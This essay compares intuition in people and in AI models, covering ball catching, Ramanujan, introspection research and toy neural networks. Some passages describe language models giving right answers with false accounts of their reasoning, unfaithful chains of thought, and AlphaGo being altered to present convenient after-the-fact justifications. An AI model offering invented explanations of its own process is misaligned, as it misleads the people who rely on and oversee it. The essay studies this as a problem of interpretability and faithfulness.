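# Why a conclusion can be available when the reasoning behind it is not: intuition in people and in AI models

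## What it means to have a conclusion without its steps

An intuition is a judgment someone makes without being aware of the reasoning, if any, that produced it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intuition* (2012) takes examples from research on experienced workers: a nurse judges that a newborn has sepsis, a firefighter predicts the course of a fire, and a chess player judges that a move is good, all without first consciously weighing the options. Psychologists and philosophers disagree about what happens before such a judgment appears. A similar disagreement has developed about artificial intelligence, because a language model (a program that writes text one word or word piece at a time) can give a right answer with a false account of how it reached that answer.

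### Catching a ball

When a ball comes straight at a fielder, the fielder has to run forward, run back or stay put. *Implicit knowledge and motor skill* (Reed, McLeod and Dienes, 2010) describes the cue that people use, which is the angle of their gaze above the horizontal. Suppose a ball approaches at horizontal speed v and will come down exactly at the observer's eye after a time T. If we ignore air resistance, then at time t the ball is a horizontal distance v(T − t) away and ½gt(T − t) above eye level, where g is the acceleration due to gravity. The tangent of the gaze angle is height divided by distance, or gt/2v. The tangent therefore grows at a steady rate, and the angle rises more and more slowly until the ball arrives. The angle rises and then falls if the ball is going to drop short, and its rise speeds up towards the end if the ball is going to pass overhead. A fielder who runs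 so that the angle keeps rising at a decreasing rate will meet the ball without working out where it will land.

People can easily tell whether they are looking up or down, so they could in principle report this cue. Yet when Reed and colleagues asked 18 people, who all rated themselves above average at ball games, how they would know which way to move, only one mentioned the angle of gaze. That person was a physics graduate student who worked from first principles and got its use wrong. Some of the others credited "experience". The rest said they watched for the top of the ball's flight. That can't be right, because fielders set off in the correct direction before the ball gets there, and the angle of gaze rises smoothly through that moment.

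Two further experiments made the question easier. In the first, 24 students imagined how their gaze would move. They described it well for most kinds of throw, with accuracy as high as 98%, but scored 28% for the ball caught at eye level, even though they were just as confident about that one. In the second, nine people caught real balls while attending to their gaze, then immediately chose the best of seven descriptions of how it had moved. One of the nine chose correctly for each person's catch closest to eye level. Six said their gaze had gone up and then stayed still, and two said it had dropped sharply at the end.

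The story about the top of the flight is a confabulation, a sincere or fluent explanation that is false and made up to fit the result. The way people are asked makes some difference. On a scale where 1 is fully correct, people who chose from a list just after an eye-level catch averaged 0.53, while people who described an imagined catch in their own words averaged 0.28. The difference was borderline statistically significant. Still, the fielders moved correctly to catch the ball, and their wrong explanation of how they did it did not interfere.

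### Ramanujan's results

Srinivasa Ramanujan was an Indian mathematician with almost no university training. *Learning from Ramanujan* (2026) recounts that he filled two notebooks with discoveries between 1903 and 1914, most of them without proof or explanation. In 1913 he sent a selection to G. H. Hardy, a mathematician at Cambridge. Hardy asked for proofs, but Ramanujan told him to verify the results and, if they held up, grant that there might be some truth in the basis of the work. Hardy's obituary *Srinivasa Ramanujan, 1887–1920* attributes the results to "mingled argument, intuition, and induction" and says Ramanujan was "entirely unable to give any coherent account" of the process.

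The most famous example comes from P. C. Mahalanobis, a friend of Ramanujan's at Cambridge, whose recollection is on the website of the Institute of Mathematical Sciences in Chennai. Mahalanobis read Ramanujan a puzzle from *The Strand Magazine* while Ramanujan stirred a pan over the fire. Mahalanobis later forgot the details, but in Quanta Magazine's (2016) version, a street has between 50 and 500 houses, numbered from 1, and the task is to find the house where the numbers to its left add up to the same total as the numbers to its right. Mahalanobis had found his answer by trial and error. Ramanujan dictated a continued fraction (a fraction whose denominator contains another fraction, and so on) whose successive terms solved the puzzle for longer and longer streets. He explained that it was immediately clear to him that the solution was a continued fraction. He then asked himself which one,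 "and the answer came to my mind".

Anyone can check that such an answer works. If the house is number m on a street of n houses, the numbers below m add up to m(m − 1)/2, and those above it to n(n + 1)/2 − m(m + 1)/2. Setting the two equal gives m² = n(n + 1)/2. Apart from the street with a single house, the smallest solutions are house 6 of 8, house 35 of 49 and house 204 of 288, and the last of these is the answer to the puzzle. Each of these house numbers is six times the previous one minus the one before that, so the continued fraction 6 − 1/(6 − 1/(6 − …)), cut off after one, two and three stages, gives 6, 35/6 and 204/35, whose numerators are the house numbers. Ramanujan may have dictated this fraction or a related one, but the solution is the same either way.

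The algebra is a *justification* of the answer because it makes the answer reasonable to accept, whether or not it produced the answer. A *causal explanation* would describe what produced the answer, in this case whatever happened in Ramanujan between hearing the puzzle and dictating the fraction. The algebra doesn't describe that, and neither does Ramanujan's own remark, which goes straight from the question to the answer.

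The notebooks show the same split on a much larger scale. Bruce Berndt, a mathematician at the University of Illinois, spent more than twenty years proving their contents. *And Free Lunch for All*, Kupershmidt's review of Berndt's five volumes, puts the number of results at 3,254. In Bhavana's interview *Fifty Golden Years with Ramanujan*, Berndt says that essentially everything now has a proof. But of the modular equations of degree seven and above (algebraic relations from the theory of elliptic functions), he says, "We have no idea how Ramanujan proceeded." Berndt had to prove the harder ones with modular forms, a theory he is sure Ramanujan did not use. G. N. Watson, an earlier editor of the notebooks, took a month to prove one pair of equations, and in 1931 he declared himself fairly certain that his proof was the same as Ramanujan's, apart from one section. He may have been right, but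 the proof would be just as good if he was wrong, so its quality is no evidence either way.

A missing derivation does not always mean that the person lacked access to it. Kupershmidt points out that Ramanujan could not afford writing paper, so he worked on a slate and copied only the final results into his notebooks. He presumably erased some of the steps. Ramanujan also told Hardy in April 1913 that the novelty of his method made him diffident about communicating it, which suggests that he had one. Hardy did not believe there was anything abnormal in Ramanujan's way of thinking, and noted that he worked from numerical examples far more than most modern mathematicians. One notebook entry looks like the product of that habit. It equates two infinite series built from the prime numbers. The coefficients agree for every power from the 2nd to the 20th, but at the 21st one side has 30 and the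 other 31, and Ramanujan crossed the entry out.

Onlookers were quick to call this intuition. According to the account on the IMSc site, Arthur Berry, who taught at King's College, once watched Ramanujan write results on the blackboard that Berry had not yet proved to the class, and concluded that Ramanujan must have reached them "by pure intuition". But Berry saw only that Ramanujan wrote the results without showing any working, which doesn't rule out that he already knew them or had worked them out in his seat.

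### Intuition, steps and introspection

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sorts philosophers' definitions of intuition into families. Some equate an intuition with a belief that a person forms without consciously inferring it from another belief. Others treat it as a disposition to believe something, or as a distinct mental state in which something seems true. Paradoxes are a problem for the belief view, because someone who has worked out which of the conflicting propositions is false often still feels inclined to believe it, and so has the intuition without the belief. The choice of definition matters less in the psychology of skill, where judgment and action usually go together.

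A forum post titled *Intuition* makes the more radical claim that people say "intuition" whenever they can't explain a result afterward, regardless of how they reached it. In its best example, a conjecture strikes someone as true, and two minutes later they find a short proof. Asked why they believe the conjecture, they now cite the proof instead of intuition. This is a plausible description of how people talk. But as the post acknowledges, the proof can't have caused the judgment, because it came later. It gave the person a justification without changing how they had reached the judgment.

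An *intermediate step* is a state between input and conclusion on which the conclusion causally depends. Roughly, changing that state while keeping everything else the same would change the conclusion. A step need not be conscious, in words, or something we would call reasoning. The fielder's changing gaze angle is an intermediate step, but the top of the ball's flight is not, even when fielders mention it.

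*Introspection* is finding out about one's own mental or internal states in a way not open to others. Sackur (2026), in *Introspection*, describes it as the ability to access one's own mental life, and contrasts it with perception, which connects a person to the world. A fielder who learns about her gaze angle from a film of herself is not introspecting, because anyone else could have learned the same thing from the film. Successful introspection gives *privileged access*, which is information a system has about itself that an observer with the same outward evidence lacks.

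### Opaque to whom, and when

Paul Humphreys, a philosopher of science, coined *epistemic opacity*, the usual term for not knowing what happens between input and output. In *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, Humphreys (2009) calls a process *epistemically opaque* to a person at a given time if the person does not know, at that time, all the elements of the process that matter to whether its result is right. The process is *essentially* opaque to that person if the person's nature makes it impossible to know them all. Humphreys thinks most computer simulations are essentially opaque to human beings, because the computations are too fast and too complex for any person or group to follow.

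Both definitions are relative to a particular person, and the weaker one is also relative to a time. What counts as relevant varies too. One mathematician may regard a line of a proof as part of what justifies the theorem, while another may find it too trivial to state. Catching a ball is opaque to nearly every catcher, but not essentially opaque, because a catcher can read about gaze angles and learn what they couldn't discover by introspection.

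The word "all" makes the weaker definition very easy to satisfy, because one unknown relevant element is enough. By that standard, a pocket calculator is opaque to most people who own one. San Pedro (2020), in *Degrees of Epistemic Opacity*, proposes treating opacity as a matter of degree, which seems the sensible fix. Beisbart (2021), in *Opacity thought through*, instead finds the definition too narrow to capture how simulations are opaque. Alvarado (2021), in *Explaining Epistemic Opacity*, argues that some opacity, including some in machine learning, does not come from any limitation of the person, in which case training or intelligence will not always remove it.

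Humphreys was defining opacity in machines, but his definition also fits minds. According to a 2026 post on the philosophy blog Crooked Timber, people are often opaque to one another in his sense, and they have no access to much of what their own brains do. A process can be opaque to the person using it but not to an observer, or the reverse. A fielder can't see his own method, though it is fairly clear to a psychologist with a camera. When Ramanujan did a calculation on his slate and wiped it off, the steps were clear to him but are opaque to Berndt. As far as anyone can tell, neither man knew the steps that led to the continued fraction.

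### Inside a neural network

One can also ask whether an AI model's workings are opaque to an outsider and whether they are opaque to the model itself. The second question is whether the model's statements about itself carry information about its workings or only repeat what anyone might guess from outside. It therefore only makes sense for systems that produce such statements, as language models do.

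A neural network consists of many simple units. Each unit takes in some numbers, multiplies each by a fixed weight, adds up the products and passes on a number that depends on the total. One run of the whole network from input to output is called a *forward pass*. The network's state at any point in the pass is a list of numbers called an *activation*. The units between input and output are called hidden units, which is slightly misleading because anyone who has the network on their own computer can print out their values. Large models are hard to understand because they have a great many of these values and the values aren't labeled.

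A language model makes one forward pass for each word or word piece it writes, adds that piece to the text, and runs again on the longer text. Many models write out some reasoning before they answer, which researchers call the *chain of thought*. The intermediate steps of such a model could be in the activations within a pass, which a reader of the text never sees, or in the written words, which become input to every later pass. A sentence in the chain of thought is a step only if the answer depends on it, and a reader can't determine that just by checking that the sentence makes sense. *Faithfulness* is the degree to which a stated explanation matches what produced the answer.

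### Two networks with the same answers

A very small example shows why answers alone do not reveal steps. Two networks each take two inputs, x1 and x2, which can be 0 or 1, and each should output 1 when exactly one of the inputs is 1. Each has two hidden units, h1 and h2. Every unit follows one rule: output 1 if the sum is positive, otherwise 0. The sums are these:

| Unit | Network A | Network B |
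|---|---|---|
| h1 | x1 + x2 − 0.5 | x1 − x2 − 0.5 |
| h2 | x1 + x2 − 1.5 | x2 − x1 − 0.5 |
| Output | h1 − h2 − 0.5 | h1 + h2 − 0.5 |

Put in (1,1). In network A the first sum is 1.5 and the second is 0.5. Both are positive, so the hidden units are (1,1). The output sum is then 1 − 1 − 0.5 = −0.5, and the answer is 0. In network B both hidden sums are −0.5, so the hidden units are (0,0), the output sum is again −0.5, and the answer is again 0. The full set of cases looks like this:

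| Input (x1, x2) | Hidden units in A | Hidden units in B | Answer of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0,0) | (0,0) | (0,0) | 0 |
| (1,0) | (1,0) | (1,0) | 1 |
| (0,1) | (1,0) | (0,1) | 1 |
| (1,1) | (1,1) | (0,0) | 0 |

A computes whether at least one input is on and whether both are, and outputs 1 if only the first is true. B computes whether only the first input is on and whether only the second is, and outputs 1 if either is true. The two networks also discard different information. A's hidden units have the same values for (1,0) and (0,1), so from there on nothing in A reflects which input was on. B's have the same values for (0,0) and (1,1), so from there on nothing in B reflects whether the inputs were both off or both on.

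Someone who sees only the answers can't tell A from B, and more testing won't help, because the networks agree on all four possible inputs. Suppose this person says that B checks for at least one and then rules out both. This explanation fits all of B's behaviour. It also justifies B's answers, since anyone who follows it will get them right, but it is false as a causal explanation of B.

Access to the hidden units lets us tell the two networks apart. On input (1,1), changing h2 in network A from 1 to 0 makes the output sum 0.5, so the answer changes from 0 to 1. In network B, setting h2 to 0 has no effect because it is already 0. Researchers do something similar, called *steering*, when they change a large model's activations during a run to see how the output changes.

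Looking inside does not end every dispute, however. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a small network, with two hidden layers of three units each, to compute this same function, and exhaustively searched the candidate explanations. They found many parts of the network that reproduced its answers perfectly on their own, and more than one way to interpret each part. Both of the candidate algorithms they tried also passed the standard causal test with a perfect score. The numbers inside the network were known, but it remained open which simpler description of them to call the steps.

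A conclusion without visible steps raises three questions, and answering one does not settle the others. The first is whether there are any steps. The toy networks have them by construction, but nobody knows whether Ramanujan reached his continued fraction through unconscious reasoning or through nothing that deserves to be called reasoning. The second is whether anyone can recover the steps, including whoever reached the conclusion. According to Sackur's summary, the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson argued in 1977 that people typically cannot do this for their own judgments and offer plausible but inaccurate explanations instead. The third is whether the conclusion can be trusted without the steps. Reliabilists, who hold that a belief is justified if the process that produced it tends to give true beliefs, would look at the track record. Ramanujan's is mixed. Kupershmidt mentions only a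 handful of seriously wrong results among the thousands in the notebooks, but Hardy says that many of the actual results were false in the early work on prime numbers, to which Ramanujan attached the greatest importance.

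## The view that the steps exist but are hidden from the person who reports

Most people can give their mother's maiden name at once, but if asked how they came up with it, they can only say that it just came to them. The psychologist George Miller used this example in 1962 to argue that the results of thinking appear in consciousness, but not the process. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, thought Miller was probably right, but pointed out that he and others who made this argument had relied on research into perception and memory. Nobody had shown that the same holds for judgment, choice and problem solving.

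People can't say how they retrieve a name, yet they talk fluently about why they took a job or like a friend. If they can't observe the process, their explanations must come from somewhere else. Nisbett and Wilson proposed that they come from causal theories, which are ideas about what usually causes what, learned mostly from one's culture. Someone who says he enjoyed a party because of the people there may only have asked himself why people in general enjoy parties, and then checked that his worst enemies weren't there. This proposal makes the claim about access easier to test, because an outsider who shares the same theories should give the same explanation.

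### Influences that people did not report

In two of their studies, Nisbett and Wilson posed as consumer researchers and asked passers-by which of four garments was the best quality. In one, 378 people compared different nightgowns. In the other, 52 people compared identical pairs of nylon stockings. People favoured whatever was furthest to the right, choosing the rightmost stockings over the leftmost by almost four to one. No one mentioned position when giving a reason, and when the interviewer asked directly whether it could have mattered, virtually everyone denied it, usually with a worried glance. The researchers had found the effect by accident, while trying and failing to influence people with the smell of the garments, and could only guess at its cause.

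In the word-pair study, 81 male psychology students memorized a list of word pairs, some of which were meant to prompt particular answers later. A student who had learned "ocean–moon", for example, should be more likely to say "Tide" when asked to name a detergent. All eight cues worked, and on average they doubled the frequency of the expected answers from 10% to 20%. When asked right afterwards why they had given an answer, students said that Tide was the best-known detergent, that their mothers used it, or that they liked the box. They almost never mentioned the word pairs, although nearly all of them could still recall nearly all of the pairs.

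When the experimenters suggested that the pairs might have played a part, about a third of the students agreed that they probably had. To check whether this was real awareness, Nisbett and Wilson divided the number of students who reported an influence by an estimate of how many the cue had really influenced. The result ranged from 0% for some words to 244% for another, so in some cases nobody noticed a real influence and in others far more people claimed one than can have felt it. Guessing would produce roughly the same pattern. But the numbers also imply that about half of the students who gave an expected answer after seeing the cue would have given it anyway, so some of those who credited the box may have been right. Nisbett and Wilson similarly concede that another factor may often have mattered more than the cue.

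The best evidence on problem solving came from a 1931 experiment by Norman Maier. He hung two cords from a ceiling, too far apart for a person holding one to reach the other, and asked people to tie the ends together. They easily found solutions such as lengthening one cord with an extension cord, and after each one Maier told them to find a different way. Most got stuck on the last solution, which was to tie a weight to one cord, swing it, and catch it while holding the other. After several minutes, Maier casually set one of the cords in motion as he wandered around the room. People typically found the answer within 45 seconds. When asked how they got the idea, they said things like "It just dawned on me." One psychology professor described thinking about swinging across a river and picturing monkeys in trees.

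Under persistent questioning, slightly less than a third of Maier's participants mentioned the moving cord. But Maier had also tried another hint, twirling a weight on a cord, and found that it didn't help anyone. Some people saw this useless hint before the useful one, and all of them said the useless hint had helped and the useful one hadn't. A weight twirling on a cord looks more like the solution than a swaying cord does, so even the people who named the right hint may just have picked the most plausible cause they could remember.

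People also made the opposite mistake of crediting influences that had no detectable effect. Nisbett and Wilson had 152 students read a selection from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunken mother accidentally lets her baby drown. Cutting a passage about the baby's messy crib made no detectable difference to how moving students found the selection, yet 86% of those who had read the passage said it added to the impact.

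The researchers admit that they chose these situations largely because they expected people to be wrong. This is a less serious problem because they were not good at choosing. Most of the stimuli they expected to matter had no effect, and many that they expected to be useless did matter. Their predictions were about as bad as the participants' reports.

### The comparison with observers

Mistakes like these don't prove that people have no access to their own mental processes. Someone with imperfect access would also make mistakes, and the shoppers may have known that position mattered but denied it to avoid looking silly. Correct answers wouldn't prove access either, because people can guess right. The argument therefore depends on comparing the people who made a judgment with outsiders who only heard the situation described.

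The fullest test is an experiment by Nisbett and Nancy Bellows, which Nisbett and Wilson report. Women read a long file on a woman applying to be a counselor at a crisis center. The experimenters varied five factors independently: whether the file said she was physically attractive, whether it said she had superb academic credentials, whether she had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk, whether she had been in a serious car accident, and whether the reader expected to meet her. Each reader rated the applicant on four qualities and then said how the factors had influenced each rating. Because different readers got different versions, the experimenters could work out how much each factor had changed the ratings. Observers, who never saw the file, answered questions such as how much they would like someone if they knew she was quite attractive.

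The table gives correlations, where 1 means that two sets of numbers rise and fall together perfectly and 0 means that they are unrelated.

| Rating of the applicant | Readers' reports and observers' guesses | Readers' reports and actual effects |
|---|---|---|
| How likable | 0.89 | −0.31 |
| How sympathetic to clients | 0.84 | 0.14 |
| How intelligent | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| How flexible | 0.77 | 0.11 |

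Readers were very poor at saying what had influenced three of their ratings, but their reports about the fourth, intelligence, correlated 0.94 with the actual effects. This accuracy doesn't show that they were introspecting, because observers, who had no mental process of their own to introspect, made guesses about intelligence that correlated 0.98 with the effects. Nisbett and Wilson had predicted this because they thought our culture has much clearer rules about what counts as a sign of intelligence than about what makes someone likable. On the other three ratings, the observers did about as badly as the readers. Nisbett and Wilson conclude that a correct report should count as awareness only if it is more accurate than the reports of observers who have a general description of the situation, which is in effect a test for privileged access.

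This demonstration is weaker than the principle it illustrates. It used only five factors, so each correlation appears to compare five pairs of averages, and with so few points even 0.84 could be a coincidence. The four results together are more convincing than any one of them. Averages can also match when individuals know things about themselves that the averages don't show. Critics soon raised this and other objections.

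The same reasoning applies to experts. Clinical psychologists and stockbrokers can say, with some accuracy, how much weight they give to different pieces of information. Nisbett and Wilson replied that these people learned in training what weights they ought to use, and might only be reciting them. A fair test would be whether a stockbroker's account of his own weights predicts his decisions better than his account of a colleague's weights. Nisbett and Wilson suspected it might not, but had no data from such a test.

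### How a mind could have steps that it cannot read

The clothing studies show that the position of the stockings influenced people's choices without their reporting it, but not that any intermediate steps connected the two. Believing in hidden steps, rather than just hidden influences, requires some account of how the mind is organized.

The philosopher Jerry Fodor offered a version of this view based on modules, which are specialized systems that use only their current input and their own store of information. According to Fodor (1985), in *Precis of The Modularity of Mind*, perception resembles thinking because it involves inference. The light that reaches the eye doesn't settle what is out there, so the visual system has to add information of its own. But perception also ignores much of what the person knows, as a reflex does. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, for example, two lines of equal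 length with arrowheads pointing in different directions still look unequal after the viewer has measured them.

That is a restriction on what gets into a module. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modularity of Mind* (2009) describes a matching restriction on what gets out, which Fodor called limited central accessibility. The states a module passes through before producing its output are unavailable to consciousness, so the person can't report them. Someone listening to a sentence probably forms representations of its sounds, its words and its grammar, one after another, but only the meaning reaches awareness.

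It is less clear whether this extends to intuitive judgment. Fodor thinks perception and language are modular, but describes thinking and problem solving as slow, largely under voluntary control and able to draw on information from anywhere in the mind. In his example, a chess move depends on what the player wants and what she believes about the game and her opponent. His modules therefore fit the fielder better than they fit Ramanujan. But a process that can draw on information from anywhere may still be hidden from introspection, and Fodor calls the higher processes deeply mysterious. Others, including the cognitive scientist Dan Sperber, hold that reasoning and decision making are modular too. That would cover every kind of intuition, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that they use a looser definition of a module.

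The theory has problems even for perception. When a single flash comes with two beeps, people report seeing two flashes, which suggests that more information from hearing gets into the visual system than the theory allows. But this gives us no reason to think that people can observe what happens there.

Stich (1978), in *Beliefs and Subdoxastic States*, describes the hidden states as *subdoxastic*, meaning psychological states that help to cause beliefs but aren't beliefs. One of his examples comes from Béla Julesz's experiments on depth perception. Julesz showed each eye the same pattern of random dots, but with a section shifted sideways in one copy. Viewers see that section in front of the rest or behind it, depending on the direction of the shift. They can't say why it looks that way, yet some state in them must register the shift.

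On Stich's account, such states differ from beliefs because people have no conscious access to them and because they are largely cut off from the rest of a person's reasoning. Suppose you believe that if a certain rule of grammar holds, then the linguist Noam Chomsky is seriously mistaken, and suppose your mind uses this rule whenever you understand a sentence. You still won't conclude that Chomsky is mistaken unless you come to believe the rule in the ordinary way, for instance by reading a linguistics paper. The account explains how people can depend on information that they can neither report nor reason with.

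Some cases are borderline. In experiments by Eckhard Hess, men compared two almost identical photographs of a young woman, one retouched to enlarge her pupils. They found her more attractive with larger pupils but couldn't say why, though some might have noticed the pupils if asked about them. Stich thinks such a question would lead them to form a new belief rather than reveal one they already had. The fielders' gaze angle is probably a similar case, since fielders may be able to notice the angle without already having a belief about how it changes during a catch.

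Hidden steps like these may or may not amount to reasoning. The philosopher Gilbert Harman argued that perception involves inference starting from the stimulation of the retina, and that these stimulations must be beliefs because inference works on beliefs. Stich accepts that there may be inference at that level but sees no reason why only beliefs could take part in it. He treats the similarity between these processes and ordinary inference as an empirical question, which nobody could settle in 1978. The hidden-steps view is compatible with either answer, because it only requires an intermediate step to make a causal difference to the conclusion.

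### Interpreting oneself

Carruthers (2011) argues that people lack direct access to many of their judgments, as well as to how they reach them. On his theory, we work out what we think with the same faculty we use to work out what other people think. This faculty has a little more evidence in our own case, because only we can hear our inner speech and see our mental images. But it still has to interpret that evidence, as it does other people's words and actions, and it can make mistakes.

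Carruthers's main example is a kind of experiment in which people write an essay against their own opinion, such as students who oppose higher tuition fees writing in favour of them. Students who believe they chose freely to do so afterwards report much weaker opposition, or even some support, but the reported opinion of those who believe they had little choice stays the same. The arguments are typically no better in one group than in the other, so the quality of the essays doesn't explain the difference. He thinks that the students who chose freely feel bad about having done something wrong, and that they choose whichever answer makes them feel better. If they are first asked how important tuition fees are, they say that the issue is unimportant, and then express as much opposition as before.

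Nisbett and Wilson use experiments of the same kind but interpret them differently. They think the writers' opinions really change without the writers noticing. In a study by Daryl Bem and Keith McConnell, people who had shifted their opinion after writing an essay reported their new opinion when asked what they had thought a week earlier. On this interpretation, the writers report their current attitude correctly and miss only the process that changed it, whereas Carruthers thinks the reported attitude is itself false. The effect of question order gives him some support, because an opinion that had already changed shouldn't change back when a different question comes first. But being asked about fees may itself change people's minds. Carruthers says there is no plausible mechanism for this, which seems hasty, since people often make up their minds when they have to give an answer.

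He also suggests that self-knowledge feels direct because the faculty that interprets people relies on a shortcut, which is to assume that anyone who thinks they are in a certain mental state is in it. We sometimes consider whether other people are lying or whether we have misunderstood them, but the shortcut rules out these doubts about ourselves. We therefore accept our first interpretation of ourselves without noticing that we have made one, so a person can confabulate and still be entirely sincere.

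A philosopher commenting on the essay doubts that interpretation alone can explain how people know their own beliefs. Saying "university fees should not be raised" in inner speech is evidence of a belief only if inner speech usually matches belief, and it is hard to see how anyone could have learned that it does without some other access to their beliefs. The commenter adds that people can be wrong about their own thoughts and still know them better than they know anyone else's. That seems right. Errors alone can't show that people's knowledge of their own thoughts is as unreliable as their knowledge of other people's. We would need something like the Nisbett and Bellows comparison to show that.

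Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber argue in *The Enigma of Reason* (2017) that most human inference is intuitive, carried out by specialized mechanisms that people can't inspect. Reasons come from another mechanism, which produces intuitions about what supports what. In their view, people find most of their reasons after the fact and use them mainly on others, to justify what they have done or to win an argument. This would explain the contrast that puzzled Nisbett and Wilson, since people often have to defend their choice of friends or jobs but don't have to defend remembering a maiden name. A reason found afterwards may still justify the conclusion.

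### One process to decide and another to justify

*Limits to Legibility*, a forum post by Kulveit (2022), makes a similar division using AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's program for the board game Go. Part of AlphaGo searches through sequences of moves, which anyone can write down and follow. Another part, a neural network, produces something like a feeling for how promising a position is, based on a huge number of games. A programmer could easily modify AlphaGo to pick out a few continuations that happen to agree with the network and present them as its explanation. Viewers might find them convincing, but would learn very little about why the network rated the position as it did.

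Kulveit suggests that people often work in the same way, with one process that reaches conclusions and another that produces justifications for them. The sign of this is that a person's conclusion hardly changes when someone refutes their stated argument.

The post therefore warns that if people have to explain everything, they will invent more arguments to cover judgments whose basis they can't see. They may also make worse decisions. A Go grandmaster who played only the moves he could best justify would be a much weaker player. And people may give up a good judgment because the argument they invented for it was bad. In the post's example, someone feels that an acquaintance wouldn't benefit from a productivity system. When asked why, he cites research he read about on Twitter, is told that the studies are weak, and backs down. He would have done better to say that he couldn't explain the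 feeling, that it probably came from meeting about a hundred people on courses, and that similar feelings had been right more than half the time.

*Limits to Legibility* supports these claims with an analogy and personal experience, but no experiments. Programmers can inspect both parts of AlphaGo, whereas the two processes in people are a hypothesis. When someone keeps a conclusion after its supporting argument has been refuted, the reason may be hidden expertise, but it may equally be stubbornness. The proposed remedy is to describe the experience behind a judgment and how such judgments have turned out. This is sensible because it helps to distinguish expertise from stubbornness. But a record of "more than half the time" is weak evidence unless we know how often productivity systems fail in general.

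### What the view predicts, and what it leaves alone

If Nisbett and Wilson are right, people should be no better at naming the causes of their judgments than observers who share their culture and know the situation. They should do well when the real cause is noticeable and plausible and has few plausible rivals. If a stranger walks up and hits you, for example, you will know why you dislike him. They should do badly when the cause is the order in which they saw things, or a comparison to whatever they saw just before, because these hardly seem like reasons. Their explanations should become more stereotyped as time passes and they forget the details. Their confidence should depend on how plausible a cause is, not on whether it is the real one, so they should sometimes be surer of a false explanation than of a true one. Nisbett and Wilson call this last prediction "eminently testable" but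 do not test it.

Nisbett and Wilson accept that we know what we are paying attention to and what sensations we are having, and that we know our emotions, evaluations and plans better than any observer does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Introspection* (2010) points out that they therefore do not treat self-knowledge and knowledge of others as completely alike. Private knowledge can also make someone better at explaining their own behaviour. For example, a man who knows that he has always loathed being slapped on the back by strangers has an advantage over an observer who doesn't know this. Nisbett and Wilson regard this as access to the contents of the mind, which they distinguish from access to its processes.

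Nisbett and Wilson's distinction between a mental process and its intermediate results is hard to apply. An acquaintance of theirs claimed to know how he had remembered his mother's maiden name. He said he first thought of his uncle's last name, which was the same. Nisbett and Wilson answer that he had reported only an intermediate result and still couldn't say how he had retrieved his uncle's name. But if he did get to his mother's maiden name by way of his uncle's name, he correctly reported one of the steps. They even allow that the professor's image of monkeys may have helped him think of the pendulum. So their thesis requires only that the operations leading from one step to the next be hidden, and it leaves open how many of the steps a person can report.

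## The view that people can report some of their steps

If you multiply 17 by 45 in your head, you can probably say afterwards how you did it. Perhaps you added 7 times 45, which is 315, to 10 times 45, which is 450, and got 765. But if you add 3 and 4, you can only report the answer, 7. Ericsson and Simon (1980), in *Verbal Reports as Data*, use sums like these to illustrate their theory of what people can report about their own thinking.

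On this theory, whatever a person is attending to sits in short-term memory, which holds only about four familiar items at a time. People can report what is there, and they can sometimes retrieve it later from long-term memory. The 315 has to stay in short-term memory until you add it to the 450. The sum of 3 and 4 comes straight from long-term memory, with no intermediate steps passing through attention. If someone asks how you got the sum, you have to infer an answer. Ericsson and Simon think many false reports come from such inferences.

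Nisbett and Wilson thought people could know the contents of their minds but not the processes. Ericsson and Simon point out that these contents are exactly the things that pass through short-term memory, so the two sides disagree less than it seems about what people can report. Ericsson and Simon also add a way to predict what people can report. The man who remembered his mother's maiden name by way of his uncle's could report that step because slow recall of this kind can leave each link in short-term memory. Recognizing a face may take only 50 to 100 milliseconds, and it leaves only the result in short-term memory.

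As someone practices a task, its steps stop passing through short-term memory. Ericsson and Simon compare this to compiling a computer program, which typically makes it run about ten times faster but hides its intermediate results. A beginner may therefore be able to report steps that an expert can't. The nurse who immediately recognizes sepsis in a newborn may once have checked the signs one by one.

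Ericsson and Simon also have an explanation for Maier's experiment with the two cords. When a hint leads straight to the answer, it may pass through short-term memory too briefly for the person to remember it. People who described the solution as coming in a single step didn't remember the swaying cord, but everyone who described more than one step did. These results fit the theory well, but the people who mentioned the cord may still have been guessing.

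### Thinking aloud and explaining oneself

Thinking aloud means saying whatever goes through your mind while you do a task, and explaining yourself means giving reasons as well. Ericsson and Simon expected these instructions to have different effects. When people think aloud, those already thinking in words only have to voice them. Those thinking in images have to find words, which takes time but shouldn't change their thinking. But people who have to justify each move must come up with information they would otherwise have ignored, and this may change what they do next.

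In a 1973 experiment by Karpf, 40 people thought aloud and 20 worked in silence while trying to work out which feature of some letters, such as size or colour, determined the right answer. The groups did not differ reliably in how many problems they solved, but the people who talked took about 50% longer. Gagné and Smith (1962) instead asked people to give a reason for every move in the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves disks between pegs. These people found shorter solutions than people who gave no reasons, and later did much better on a harder version.

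Fox, Ericsson and Best (2011), in *Do procedures for verbal reporting of thinking have to be reactive?*, combined 94 studies, with nearly 3,500 participants, that compared people who spoke while they worked with people who kept silent. Thinking aloud had no detectable effect on how well people did (the correlation was −0.03), while people who described or explained what they were doing did better than those who kept silent. Both kinds of talking tended to slow people down. There seem to be exceptions. In some experiments, talking made people worse at recognizing faces or solving puzzles that take a sudden insight, and these tasks are closer to intuition than most.

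An unchanged score shows that talking didn't disturb the work, but not that what people said was true. For evidence of that, Ericsson and Simon rely on studies that compare people's words with their actions. In a card-sorting experiment by Dulany and O'Connell (1963), people stated the rule they were following and then placed the card. On all but 11 of 34,408 trials, they put it where they had said they would. Some may have followed a rule only because they had just announced it, but even then the rule was one of the steps that led to the choice.

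In the Tower of Hanoi study, asking people for reasons made them plan more carefully. The reasons they gave may therefore have been true of the moves they made, but they would be a poor guide to how the same people play when nobody asks for reasons.

### What Nisbett and Wilson asked people

Ericsson and Simon argue that Nisbett and Wilson mostly asked questions that people couldn't answer from memory. In many of the studies, enough time had passed for the relevant information to leave short-term memory. People also had to theorize to answer some questions. For example, readers of the Updike passage had to say how it would have affected them without the messy crib. They had never read that version, so they could only guess.

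The same problem affects any study in which each person sees only one version of the materials. Experimenters find the effect by comparing groups, which no participant can do. In *Self-reports on mental processes*, Nihm argues that such designs, especially when they involve deception, are ideal for making people look as if they lack insight into themselves.

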